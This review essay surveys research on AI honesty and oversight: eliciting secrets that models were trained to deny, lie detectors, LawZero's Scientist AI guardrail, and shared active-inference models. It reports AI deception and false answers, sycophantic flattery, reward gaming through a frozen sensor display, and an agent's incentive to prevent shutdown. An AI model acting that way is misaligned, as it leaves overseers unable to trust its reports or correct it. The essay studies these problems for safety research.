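These ideas are hard to test on questions that nobody can answer, so researchers use models that hide something the researchers already know. They then try to extract it with methods that don't depend on knowing it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. Some knew the user's gender and adapted their advice to it, some followed coded instructions, and the rest gave hints about a secret word. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess each secret. The most effective technique was to write the opening of the trained model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This revealed the user's gender or the coded instruction more than 90% of the time, but was much less effective for the secret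 words. Tools that read the model's internal activity also helped, though less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without activating the secret. Karvonen and colleagues later tested their activation oracles on similar models.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared ways to make models more honest in five settings. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to questions when the user seemed to want to cause harm. The researchers barred the techniques from using examples from the settings themselves, because overseers wouldn't have such examples for questions they couldn't check. Training on unrelated examples of honesty did carry over to these settings, raising the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%, which still left about a third of the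 answers dishonest.

Secrets that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to extract than ones that arise in ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models usually refused or gave false answers, but occasionally told the truth, so they had the knowledge. Over ten attempts at each question, one small model revealed 26% of the relevant facts before general honesty training and 73% after it. The training data didn't mention the censored topics, so the model must already have known the facts. But training on ordinary conversations also helped, which suggests that some of the gain came from disrupting the censorship. No technique eliminated false answers.

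The models in all these studies had learned to hide something, but the theorem concerns an agent that learns the wrong lesson from correct feedback. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. It studied methods that look for a model's sense of truth using correct answers only to easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, or no correct answers at all. One test stated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, and then asked which solution was right. The methods did worse because they often picked up the character's agreement instead of correctness. On a test of whether political statements were accurate, most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning. The main tests used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but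 they show that truth isn't always the easiest pattern to find.

### Describing the evaluator to the agent

Harris and colleagues try to use an agent's tendency to simulate its evaluator. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator's flaws. After training, the prompt describes an evaluator without flaws. If the agent has learned to give whatever answer the described evaluator would accept, describing a perfect evaluator should make it tell the truth.

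They tested this on a small language model that had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. They designed the training reward to give the model points for agreeing with wrong answers, and included a description of how suggestible the evaluator was in the prompt. After training, when the prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after the same training without descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement.

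In a second experiment, on political articles, the model scored 64.8% for even-handedness when trained with the method, compared with 49.8% after ordinary training on the same biased data. It had scored 82.0% before either kind of training, so the method only partly prevented the decline. The method also requires developers to recognise an evaluator's flaws well enough to describe them, and the weather evaluator who didn't know about sea fog couldn't have warned the agent about it.

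### Checking whether an agent is lying

An overseer who can't guarantee honesty might still hope to detect lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, question much of the earlier evidence on lie detection. A model that has learned to deny something may no longer believe it, or may deny it by reflex, and in either case it isn't lying. They therefore trained 13 models whose chains of thought showed that they held the relevant belief. One model believed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked.

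The researchers measured "balanced accuracy", the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest. Guessing gives 0.50. Three detectors that didn't read the models' reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told a model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82. That score is probably too high, since the researchers kept only cases in which the written reasoning revealed the belief. Reading the chain of thought would also be less useful if newer models write down less of their reasoning.

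Training the detectors on more lies doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise their own lies. The models' AUC for distinguishing lies from honest answers rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types.

One explanation, Hopkins and colleagues suggest, is that a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers. In some of their tests, models chose a wrong option because it had a star beside it, then justified the choice without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled these justifications lies, but the models may have had no access to the star's influence. Haiku similarly described a method of addition that it hadn't used. If models lack this access, even an honest agent could report that it expects a flu outbreak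 to fill the ward and still be unable to explain why it called in the nurses.

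## Scientist AI: predictions that must pass through a readable causal model

If an AI system can't reliably explain an answer after giving it, developers could make it state its reasons first and calculate the answer from them. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build such a system, called Scientist AI. Given a question, it would propose relevant causes in ordinary language, estimate how likely they are, and use those estimates to calculate the probability of an answer. It would not be an agent itself, but LawZero hopes people will use it for research and to check the actions of agents they don't fully trust.

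*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) presented the plan. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) gave a non-technical overview, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) added a formal safety argument. The overview calls the two main parts the estimator and the generator. The estimator corresponds roughly to the "inference machine" in the 2025 paper and the "Predictor" in the July paper, and the generator corresponds roughly to the "world model" in the 2025 paper and the "Explainer" in the July paper.

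### Separating claims from facts

A model that learns to predict human text also learns to repeat people's mistakes. LawZero therefore plans to rewrite the training text so that each claim names its source, which Fornasiere and colleagues call contextualization. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true even though Ptolemy was wrong. If someone flooded the internet with text claiming that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would become more likely to repeat the claim. Scientist AI would learn that many sources make the claim, and would still have to infer whether it is true.

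Under the July paper's rules, only direct measurements, computation outputs and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a certain source made a statement at a certain time. When a record contains a claim, the generator must include the claim's truth among the record's possible causes. For example, a doctor may have written that asthmatics need intensive care because they do, or because the hospital's guidelines required it. Users could then ask whether the claim is true, not just what a doctor would say. The paper lists requirements for rewriting data this way but gives no algorithm for it.

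Attribution alone would not have prevented the asthma error, because the low death rate among asthmatic patients was a correct measurement.

### Weighing explanations

The estimator is a neural network that takes a question and returns a probability. Its training target is the answer one would get by considering every possible causal theory and giving more weight to theories that are short and fit the data:

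weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)
P(answer) = sum over all theories of weight × P(answer | theory)

The weights add up to 1. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the other's weight.

Suppose two equally short theories explain the pneumonia records equally well. In one, asthma itself protects patients, and 5% of asthmatics sent home would die. In the other, intensive care protects them, and 20% would die at home. An ordinary network might learn either theory. The estimator should average the two and estimate 12.5%, which is high enough to make a doctor hesitate. Evidence about how hospitals treat asthmatics would shift the weight towards the second theory.

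No computer can go through every theory, so the estimator can only approximate this answer. The generator proposes a few statements relevant to the question, along with the causal links between them. The estimator then estimates how likely the statements are, and the system averages over several such sets. The system can tolerate misleading or self-serving arguments from the generator because the generator does not set the probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to a mathematical proof from an untrustworthy author, which a trustworthy checker can still verify.

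*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that no amount of data about correlations can reveal the correct causal model without causal assumptions or experiments. This is true, but the training data would also include the results of medical studies and other experiments. Some theories would still be impossible to tell apart, as Bengio and colleagues accept in the July paper. The honest answer would then be a compromise like 12.5%, and someone would have to run an experiment to improve on it.

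### Checking a program before it runs

Suppose a coding agent at a hospital wants to run a program that deletes a folder to free disk space. In a comment, the program's author wrote that the folder holds only temporary files. Before the program runs, Scientist AI has to estimate the risk that the hospital will permanently lose patient records. With invented probabilities, the check could go like this:

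1. The system records as a fact that the program deletes the folder. It records the comment only as something the author wrote.
2. The generator proposes two statements that matter: "the folder holds only temporary files" and "the hospital's backup works". It also proposes that deleting the folder will destroy patient records if the folder contains them and the backup is broken.
3. The estimator gives the first statement a probability of 70% and the second 90%.
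4. The chance that the folder contains records and the backup is broken is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%. In that case the loss is certain. Otherwise there is a 0.1% risk from other causes, the same as if the program doesn't run.

P(loss | do(run)) = 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.001 ≈ 3.1%
P(loss | do(not run)) = 0.1%

5. A separate program, the guardrail, decides whether to allow the action. The July paper's rule is to block it if

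log-odds(loss | do(run)) − log-odds(loss | do(not run)) ≥ α

Here the odds of a loss rise about 32-fold, a difference of 3.5 in log-odds. If the designers set the limit at a tenfold rise (α = 2.3), the guardrail blocks the program. A system that treated the author's comment as fact would have found no extra risk and let the program run.

A hospital administrator could read the two statements, their probabilities and the causal links. She could then check whichever statement she doubted and add what she found.

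| What the administrator establishes | Risk of loss if the program runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.1% | Block |
| The folder contains patient records | 10.1% | Block |
| The backup works | 0.1% | Allow |
| The folder holds only temporary files | 0.1% | Allow |

She could also challenge the causal links. Perhaps the backup copies every deletion overnight, so anything the program deletes will vanish from the backup too. The generator left out this link, and adding it would raise the risk to about 30%, even if the backup works perfectly.

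The definition of harm is also open to challenge. The guardrail in the 2025 plan estimates the chance of violating at least one of several plausible readings of a safety rule. If a day without patient records also counts as harm under one reading, a working backup may not be enough.

The administrator can't see why the estimator gave the author's comment a 70% chance of being true. Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question any part of an explanation and get a more detailed one, which might cite the folder's name or the author's past mistakes. But each new explanation has new probabilities, which come from a network that nobody can read.

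### The bottleneck

Fornasiere and colleagues describe this design as an information bottleneck because predictions must pass through a causal model whose variables are named in ordinary language. They expect this to make goals harder to hide. Suppose the estimator acquired a preference for letting the agent's programs run. To get this program approved, it would have to overstate the chance that the backup works or that the folder holds only temporary files, and the administrator can check both.

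Here, changing the probability of one statement changes the answer, whereas the StarCraft agent's graph had no effect on its moves. That makes the explanation much more faithful, provided the system uses it. But the July paper also allows the estimator to answer directly, without the generator. An overseer who wants the bottleneck would have to insist on the slower method for every important decision.

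### Training without consequences

A recommender rewarded for clicks may learn to change its users' opinions. LawZero wants to remove this kind of incentive by training the estimator on a fixed set of data and never scoring it on what happens after people use its answers. Developers would also have to avoid using those outcomes to choose between versions of the estimator. The overview calls this property consequence invariance. The estimator would still learn to predict the consequences of actions, including its own answers, but training would not favour answers that bring about particular results.

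The July paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous estimator anyway:

P(dangerous estimator) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when randomly initialised networks are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

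Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail watches a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong approvals per user. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all of them occurring would be 10^−20,000. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single false belief, for example that isolation helps anxious people, could cause thousands of errors at once. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could show that R is too high by finding many dangerous networks, but if they found none, R could still be high.

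The theorem also measures danger using the probabilities that the training data justify. A guardrail that accepted the asthma rule because the hospital's records supported it would therefore not count as dangerous. The overseer's main protection against such false beliefs is being able to read the causal model.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose people ask Scientist AI how likely a bank is to fail this month. If it publishes a figure below 50%, depositors stay calm and the real chance is 5%. If it publishes a higher figure, they withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. An answer q is accurate only if it stays correct after publication:

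q = P(bank fails | do(publish q))

Both 5% and 95% meet this condition. A system optimized only for accuracy could give either answer, and that answer would determine whether the bank survived.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system about a hypothetical world in which nobody sees its answer. This keeps the system from steering events, but the answer may be wrong if depositors do see it. The overview proposes asking the estimator what would happen if it gave each of various answers, without training it on which outcome followed. A separate program with rules that people can inspect would then choose what to publish. It might choose 5% because that answer does less harm.

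Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting these hypothetical answers right is an open problem. One difficulty is that the bank's depositors will react to only one published figure. The July paper suggests creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how much a system could learn about bank panics that way.

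### Whether words keep their meaning

The administrator assumes that "the backup works" has its ordinary meaning, but inside the network the statement might mean something closer to "an inspector would conclude that the backup works". The network would then miss any fault that an inspector would miss, like the human simulator in the SmartVault.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio replies that the system should express hidden causes in natural language, so that people can ask about things nobody has directly observed. The July paper adds that the words should keep their meaning because the same statement has to help explain measurements, translations, contradictions and the claims of many different people. A private meaning would still have to fit all this evidence, and it would make the theory longer. The attributed training text should also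 help, because it gives the system a separate way to express what an inspector would conclude.

This makes a human simulator less likely than ordinary training does, but doesn't rule one out. Bengio and colleagues treat the meaning of words as an assumption that experiments should test, for example by rephrasing or translating a question and checking that the answer stays the same. A network that consistently used the inspector's meaning could pass such tests. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a network may know things that can't be put into words, which would be a case of ontology mismatch.

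### The price of a readable model

A system that has to reason in short, readable statements might predict less accurately than one that doesn't. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the theory readable but leaving the calculations to a neural network. The rules of Go fit on a page, for example, but playing well takes a large network. They claim this division can match or beat the accuracy of a single opaque network. They expect explicit causes to carry over better to new situations, and the theory can generate unlimited practice data for the network.

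Their argument is weakest where no short theory exists, as may be true of recognising a face. As a last resort, they allow the generator to write out the parameters of a specialised machine-learning predictor as its "theory", which people could not readily understand. They also expect the network's intuitive answer to be generally uninterpretable but often more precise than its causal explanation. Anyone who wants the most accurate answer therefore has a reason to bypass the causal model.

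Evidence from smaller systems is mixed. Caruana's readable pneumonia model predicted deaths slightly better than every other method his team tried, while Yu and colleagues' StarCraft graphs became less accurate with fewer arrows. Neither system was built to model the world in general.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the July paper, states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The reasoning is that a system with a hidden goal would have to give false probabilities, which the training penalises. Even if that is right, it concerns honesty and doesn't show that explanations can be made readable without reducing accuracy.

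LawZero's design papers offer little experimental evidence on this. The overview describes plans to test each component at increasing scale but reports no results, and the July paper leaves its claims about accuracy untested. The closest results in the 2025 paper come from earlier studies in which researchers trained networks to propose causal models in narrow domains. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown these methods work at the scale of leading AI systems.

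### Proofs instead of probabilities

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, also relies on a world model that people can inspect, but it requires a proof, whereas Scientist AI would give a probability. People audit the model and a precise definition of "safe". The AI system must then prove that its plan is safe according to that model, and a separate program checks the proof. Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, a research programme for the British government agency ARIA, to develop this approach.

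For the hospital's program, a proof might show that no patient record can be lost if the folder holds only temporary files. If the folder held patient records instead, the proof would still be valid, but the records would be lost. The people who audit the model would have to notice that the assumption is false, whereas Scientist AI would show a 30% chance of this. However, anyone can check a proof without trusting the network that wrote it, and there is no such check for the 30% estimate.

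The two approaches could work together. Bengio and colleagues suggest that when a guardrail rejects an action, the operator could fall back on a simpler AI system guaranteed to stay within narrow limits.

### Whether companies would use it

Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges most leading companies are still pursuing autonomous agents, under pressure to make profits and cut costs. A system that only answers questions can't replace an agent that repairs software or books travel. LawZero therefore mainly offers these companies a guardrail, which would let them keep their agents while blocking the most dangerous actions.

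Bengio also stresses that Scientist AI could reuse much of the existing technology. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that training could use the standard algorithm for neural networks with a different objective. Wiblin, who interviewed him, lists the objective and the data format as the main differences from current practice.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Bengio argues that a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. This means training the guardrail at the scale of the leading models. LawZero has about $35 million according to Wiblin, or $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. LawZero hopes to demonstrate the method on a smaller scale and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the rest.

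The 2025 plan includes a cheaper version that adapts an existing language model to estimate risks and give short explanations. Companies could adopt it much sooner, but it would start from a network trained to imitate people, which the full design is meant to avoid. The July theorem doesn't cover a guardrail built this way, so overseers would have to test whether its explanations were honest.

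## Proposals for people and AI agents to share one model

Scientist AI would show people its causal model and let them challenge it. Other researchers want people and agents to share a model that both can read and change, so that a nurse could add what she knows about her ward as easily as the agent could tell her its conclusions. Model reconciliation did some of this for the rescue robot, but the robot already had a planning model in words its supervisor understood. A more general scheme needs a standard form for the model. One group takes that form from active inference, a theory used mainly in neuroscience that treats perception, learning and action as kinds of statistical inference.

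### A model that includes the agent's preferences

An active inference agent has a generative model, which describes how hidden states of the world produce what the agent observes. Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022) present *pymdp*, a software library in which a designer writes this model as four tables of probabilities, A, B, C and D.

Suppose an agent manages staffing on a hospital ward. The ward is either coping or overstretched, but the agent can't see which. It sees only whether the queue is short or long. With invented figures, its tables might hold the following:

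- D, the starting beliefs: the ward is equally likely to be coping or overstretched.
- A, the observations: the queue is long 10% of the time when the ward is coping and 70% of the time when it is overstretched.
- B, the transitions: if the agent calls in extra nurses, the ward will be coping with a probability of 90%. If the agent waits, the ward stays as it is.
- C, the preferences: the agent wants to see a short queue 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time.

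The agent sees a long queue and updates its beliefs:

P(overstretched | long queue) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 87.5%

It then scores each action by its expected free energy, G, and lower scores are better. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) divides G into two parts. Risk measures how far the observations that the agent predicts differ from those it prefers. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. Write Q for the probabilities the agent predicts if it takes the action, and H(s) for the uncertainty (entropy) of the observation in state s, which is 0.325 for a coping ward and 0.611 for an overstretched one. Then

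risk = sum over observations of Q(o) × ln(Q(o) / C(o))
ambiguity = sum over states of Q(s) × H(s)
G = risk + ambiguity
P(action) ∝ e^(−G)

| Action | Chance that the ward copes | Chance of a short queue | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call nurses | 90% | 84% | 0.017 | 0.354 | 0.371 |
| Wait | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0.817 | 0.575 | 1.392 |

The last formula gives "call nurses" a probability of 74%, so the agent calls them. The same score can also be split into the value of the expected observations and the information they would provide. An agent that minimises it therefore has a reason to seek information when it is unsure, for example by switching on a light in a dark room.

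*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) points out that the four tables make the choice of action explicit. They determine what the agent does, so an overseer who changes an entry changes the agent's behaviour. If the ward manager knows that extra nurses couldn't arrive until tomorrow, she can edit table B so that calling them has no effect today. Both actions then score 1.392, and the agent is indifferent between them. The tie also shows her that table C doesn't account for what nurses cost. Unlike the world models in earlier cases, this one includes the agent's objective, so she can check that too.

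A more serious mistake in this example is that the preferences are about what the display reads, not how the ward is doing. Suppose the agent could also freeze the queue display so that it always reads "short". Ambiguity would be 0 because the reading would be the same in every state, and risk would be only 0.105. Freezing the display would therefore score better than calling the nurses, although the agent would learn nothing from the display again. The owner of the SmartVault faced the same problem with a camera that could be fooled. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* also allows designers to define preferences over hidden states. If the agent wanted the ward to be coping 90% of the time, calling the nurses would score better, at 0.354 compared with 1.651 for freezing the display. An overseer can see from table C which kind of preference the designers chose, but she still has to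 trust that "coping" means the same thing in the model as it does to her.

### Agents that describe their own beliefs

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, propose using active inference to build explainable AI systems. One reason is that designers label every factor in the generative model, so someone who understands such models can see what each factor contributes. The other is that an agent could have extra layers that monitor its own reasoning, and could report what they detect.

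The design has three levels. The lowest infers what is happening in the world and chooses actions. The middle level uses the lowest level's conclusions as data and controls attention, for instance by giving more weight to one source of evidence. The top level keeps track of where attention is directed. For example, the lowest level might conclude that the ward is overstretched, the middle level might give the queue more weight than the nurses' messages, and the top level would track that weighting so that the system could report it. A large language model would then put the report into ordinary language.

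The labels are an advantage over the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where researchers had to guess what each feature meant. But the spoken report is less reliable than the tables. Albarracin and colleagues call language models black boxes. Like the language model that spoke for the wheelchair robot, one that translated the tables could leave out an important belief or add a plausible one that isn't in them. An overseer would therefore need access to the tables as well as the report.

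The proposal presents a design but no experiment. It cites an earlier simulation of an agent that reported its own emotional states, which is very different from an agent explaining decisions in a hospital. All of its authors held positions at VERSES, an AI company whose research lab works on active inference.

The model can also become too large. A ward described by 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million possible states, so table B would need about a trillion entries for each action. Designers can avoid this by splitting the model into parts that hardly affect one another, but someone has to know where to split it. The number of action sequences to score also grows quickly, reaching almost 10 million with 5 possible actions at each of 10 steps. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* suggests that an agent could stop evaluating any sequence that starts badly, but acknowledges that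 this won't be enough for long plans.

### Passing beliefs between agents

Many agents could also use one agent's readable model to communicate. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) propose networks of people and machines that share parts of their generative models. Their example is a person locked alone in a dark room with an elephant, who has to feel a tail, then several legs, then a trunk before working out what is there. Six people spread around the room can work it out much faster by telling one another what they feel, but only if they share the concepts "tail", "leg" and "trunk" and have words for them.

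People and AI agents need to share only part of their models. When several people are in a room, for example, each person's model has one part for what is in the room and another for where that person is standing, and only beliefs about what is in the room are worth pooling. Friston and colleagues represent this structure as a factor graph, a network whose nodes are the parts of a probability model. Messages inside an agent update its own beliefs, while messages between agents update the parts they have in common. Each message contains probabilities, so the recipient learns how confident the sender is.

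Suppose a nurse and an agent both start out thinking there is a 50% chance of a flu outbreak. Each then separately sees evidence that makes an outbreak three times as likely as no outbreak. If they pool their evidence, the odds are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. But if the nurse's evidence was an alert from the agent, they would be counting the same evidence twice, and the correct figure would be 75%. Messages therefore need to record where the evidence came from. Friston and colleagues want each message to include its origin and the part of the model it concerns.

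Sharing a model can also weaken oversight. If the nurse took her beliefs about flu from the agent, her agreement would no longer be a check on it. If a hospital's staff and software had both worked from the asthma rule, nobody would have been there to object to it. Friston and colleagues recognise the general danger and want networks to preserve diverse perspectives. They cite research in which agents that prefer certain partners form echo chambers, but they leave open how an overseer could share a model with an agent and still judge it independently.

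Such a network would need a common language. In 2022, Friston and colleagues doubted that unmodified English would suffice, because programs trained to write prompts for language models often produced nonsense that still worked. They pointed instead to a standard then being drafted at the IEEE, an engineering standards body. According to IEEE (2025), its standards board approved the standard, IEEE 2874-2025, on 28 May 2025, and it is now active. IEEE Spectrum compares one of its two components, the Hyperspace Modelling Language, to the nouns and verbs that describe what a thing is and does, and the other, the Hyperspace Transaction Protocol, to grammar.

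The Spatial Web Foundation (2025), which promotes the standard, lists better explainability and transparency among its benefits. The evidence for this is thin. The IEEE's description covers describing objects, relationships and activities, controlling access to devices and data, and writing contracts that machines can carry out. It doesn't mention a format for an agent's beliefs or preferences. Two systems could both use the standard's term for "ward" and still have no way to query each other's reasons for predicting that the ward will be busy. The standard is also less independent of its advocates than the IEEE's name may suggest, because its content is identical to a document the foundation supplied. Gabriel René, who chaired the working group, is an author of both active inference papers.

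Friston and colleagues estimated that shared intelligence was eight years away, or around 2030, and described even a software demonstration of it as "aspirational". In related work on a smaller scale, *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (2026) proposes that a business keep one shared model of its operations that includes the world model of each person or AI agent. This would work better in a company whose staff already agree on what counts as an order or a delivery than in a hospital ward whose staff disagree about what is causing the delays.

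### Whether agreement on beliefs is enough

Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety, argues in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* that agreement on models matters more than agreement on goals. In active inference, an agent compares plans of predicted states and actions, and carries out the first step of the best one, so a "goal" is only a predicted state that the agent may abandon at the next step. Leventov therefore thinks that people should try to align the models that generate these predictions.

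Leventov divides a generative model into methods, science and facts. Methods include standards of evidence, logic and ethical reasoning. Science covers how the world works, and facts cover its current state. Agreement on methods matters most, because two parties who reason the same way can use evidence to settle their scientific disagreements, and then their factual ones. If they agree on all three, they should arrive at the same plans.

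In Leventov's example, a person and an AI system could both accept an instruction to make people happy but disagree about what happiness is, how to measure it, and whether a plan that made other living beings miserable would be acceptable. Agreeing on the goal would do little to resolve these disagreements, just as wanting patients to live would not have corrected the asthma rule.

However, part of the argument is true by definition. Leventov counts ethical reasoning as part of the model, so two parties who agree on the model already agree on much of what they ought to do. If the model covered only causes and effects, agreeing on it would not be enough for them to agree on what to do. A hospital and a health insurer could accept the same death rates for every treatment and still want different patients to receive intensive care.

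One reader raised an objection that applies even if ethics is included. If someone copies an agent and puts both copies in a place with only enough resources for one, the copies have to compete even though their beliefs, methods and preferences are identical. For example, two identical rescue robots with nearly flat batteries could have only one charger between them. Each has the same preference, "my battery is full", but "my" refers to a different robot in each. No exchange of information about the charger would remove the conflict. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat.

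An agent and its overseer can compete for control even if they share a causal model. They might agree completely about what would happen if the overseer shut the agent down, and that shared prediction could give the agent a reason to prevent the shutdown.

In later writing, Leventov describes alignment as a problem of translation between minds. Two parties with different information and interests want to manage something together, such as a hospital. They exchange descriptions of it, each revises its own model, and they look for a plan that both consider beneficial. They act on the plan, make new observations and talk again. Leventov expects AI systems to notice more and more things that people miss, so people would have to do most of the learning. This implies that researchers should try to understand a network's own concepts rather than search it for human ones.

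This approach accounts for ontology mismatch better than any method that assumes a common vocabulary, but the overseer would have to learn concepts that no human has needed before. Leventov also explicitly sets aside deception and differences in bargaining power, but an overseer can't ignore them, because she has to judge whether the agent is translating honestly and be able to stop it if they fail to agree.

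### A teacher, a student and an assistant

*Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain, 2025) gives an imagined everyday example of this kind of exchange. Dr. Di teaches physics and prefers students to discover ideas for themselves. Her student Ty keeps misapplying Newton's third law, which says that when one object pushes another, the second pushes back equally hard. An ordinary AI assistant would suggest a worksheet. Lev, the assistant in the example, notices that Ty's diagrams are correct but her spoken explanations are wrong, and asks Dr. Di whether the language might be confusing Ty. They test the idea together, Dr. Di switches from reteaching diagrams to teaching vocabulary, and Lev records what they learned for future lessons.

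Jain describes the relationship with four changing quantities. Dr. Di has a world model, W^H, which includes her beliefs about how Ty learns, and a set of goals, G^H. Lev has its own versions, W^A and G^A. Write d_W for the distance between the two world models and d_G for the distance between the two sets of goals. If Dr. Di blames the diagrams and Lev blames the language, d_W is above zero. If Dr. Di wants Ty to understand the physics deeply and Lev wants to raise her test scores, d_G is above zero. As a rough sketch of what to train for, Jain suggests

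score = task reward − λ_W × d_W − λ_G × d_G

where λ_W and λ_G set how heavily each kind of disagreement counts.

Jain proposes local alignment, which means comparing only the variables and goals that matter to the current task, because nobody could compare everything Dr. Di believes with everything in Lev's model. Lev and Dr. Di would need to compare their views on Ty, her diagrams and her vocabulary, but not on the rest of physics. This would also keep the shared model small enough to read.

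If both parties draw their beliefs as causal graphs, they can measure the distance between the graphs by counting the arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to turn one into the other. Dr. Di starts with an arrow from "trouble with diagrams" to "wrong explanations". Lev instead has an arrow from "confusion about words" to "wrong explanations". Turning her graph into his means removing one arrow and adding another, so the distance is 2. After the test, Dr. Di redraws her graph to match Lev's, and the distance is 0.

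The measure would also have been 0 if Lev had copied Dr. Di's graph at the start or talked her into a false one. Copying her graph, which is a form of flattery, is the easiest way to reach 0. Suppose testing Lev's idea would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis from 40% to 70%, which is worth 0.3 points of task reward, but would require a lesson in which the two graphs differ. If the penalty is 0.2 points for each differing arrow and totals 0.4 for that lesson, Lev would score higher by agreeing with Dr. Di and leaving Ty confused.

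Jain doesn't want assistants to copy people's beliefs. When the evidence strongly contradicts the expert, the assistant should say so and offer another explanation. One suggestion is to reward disagreements that lead to a test neither side would have run alone. Another is to check how the assistant responds to a mistaken expert, such as whether Lev challenges Dr. Di or gives in when she says that Ty just needs more practice. Jain also warns that training against flattery can produce an overconfident or manipulative assistant.

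Other measures would be harder to do well on just by agreeing. Lev and Dr. Di could each predict how the other would answer "what if" questions, which tests whether they understand each other even if they disagree. Researchers could also record how much time Dr. Di spends checking Lev's suggestions, or introduce an error into the shared model and see whether her decisions get worse.

To train such assistants, Jain proposes simulated worlds in which each party sees only part of the situation. Lev might see quiz results while Dr. Di sees how Ty behaves in class, so neither can work out the problem alone. The assistant would keep an explicit graph that people can edit, and a language model would turn conversations into changes to that graph. The graph would expose Lev's reasoning only if Lev also based its advice on it. If the language model updated the graph but chose its advice some other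 way, Dr. Di would be editing a diagram with as little influence as the one beside the StarCraft agent.

Jain calls this a research agenda and reports no experiments. Jain's argument starts from evidence that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Nobody has yet shown that a shared causal model would change that.

### Judgement that nobody can write out

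A shared model can contain only what its users manage to put into it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that some of the best reasoning can't be put into one. Kulveit's main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. It searches through possible sequences of moves, which anyone can write down, but it relies on a neural network to evaluate how promising a position is. Those evaluations draw on a huge number of past games, and nobody can trace them back to particular ones. A shared model could therefore include AlphaGo's search but not its evaluations of positions, which are the most important part of its reasoning.

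Kulveit thinks human experts are similar. A Go grandmaster who played only the moves easiest to justify would play worse. People also seem to reach conclusions by one process and produce justifications by another, so the argument someone gives may not be the reason for their belief. Demanding explicit reasons can then encourage people to invent them. AlphaGo could be made to produce similar justifications by searching for a few sequences of moves that happen to support the network's evaluation. These might convince an observer without explaining why the network rated the position highly.

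Knowledge can be lost when someone refutes an invented reason. Suppose Dr. Di feels that a worksheet would be bad for Ty but can't say why. When Lev asks for a reason, she mentions a study she once read. Lev correctly points out that the study was weak, so she gives in and they remove the arrow from their graph. But her feeling may have come from teaching hundreds of students, and the study's faults have no bearing on that. This could happen more often with a more fluent assistant.

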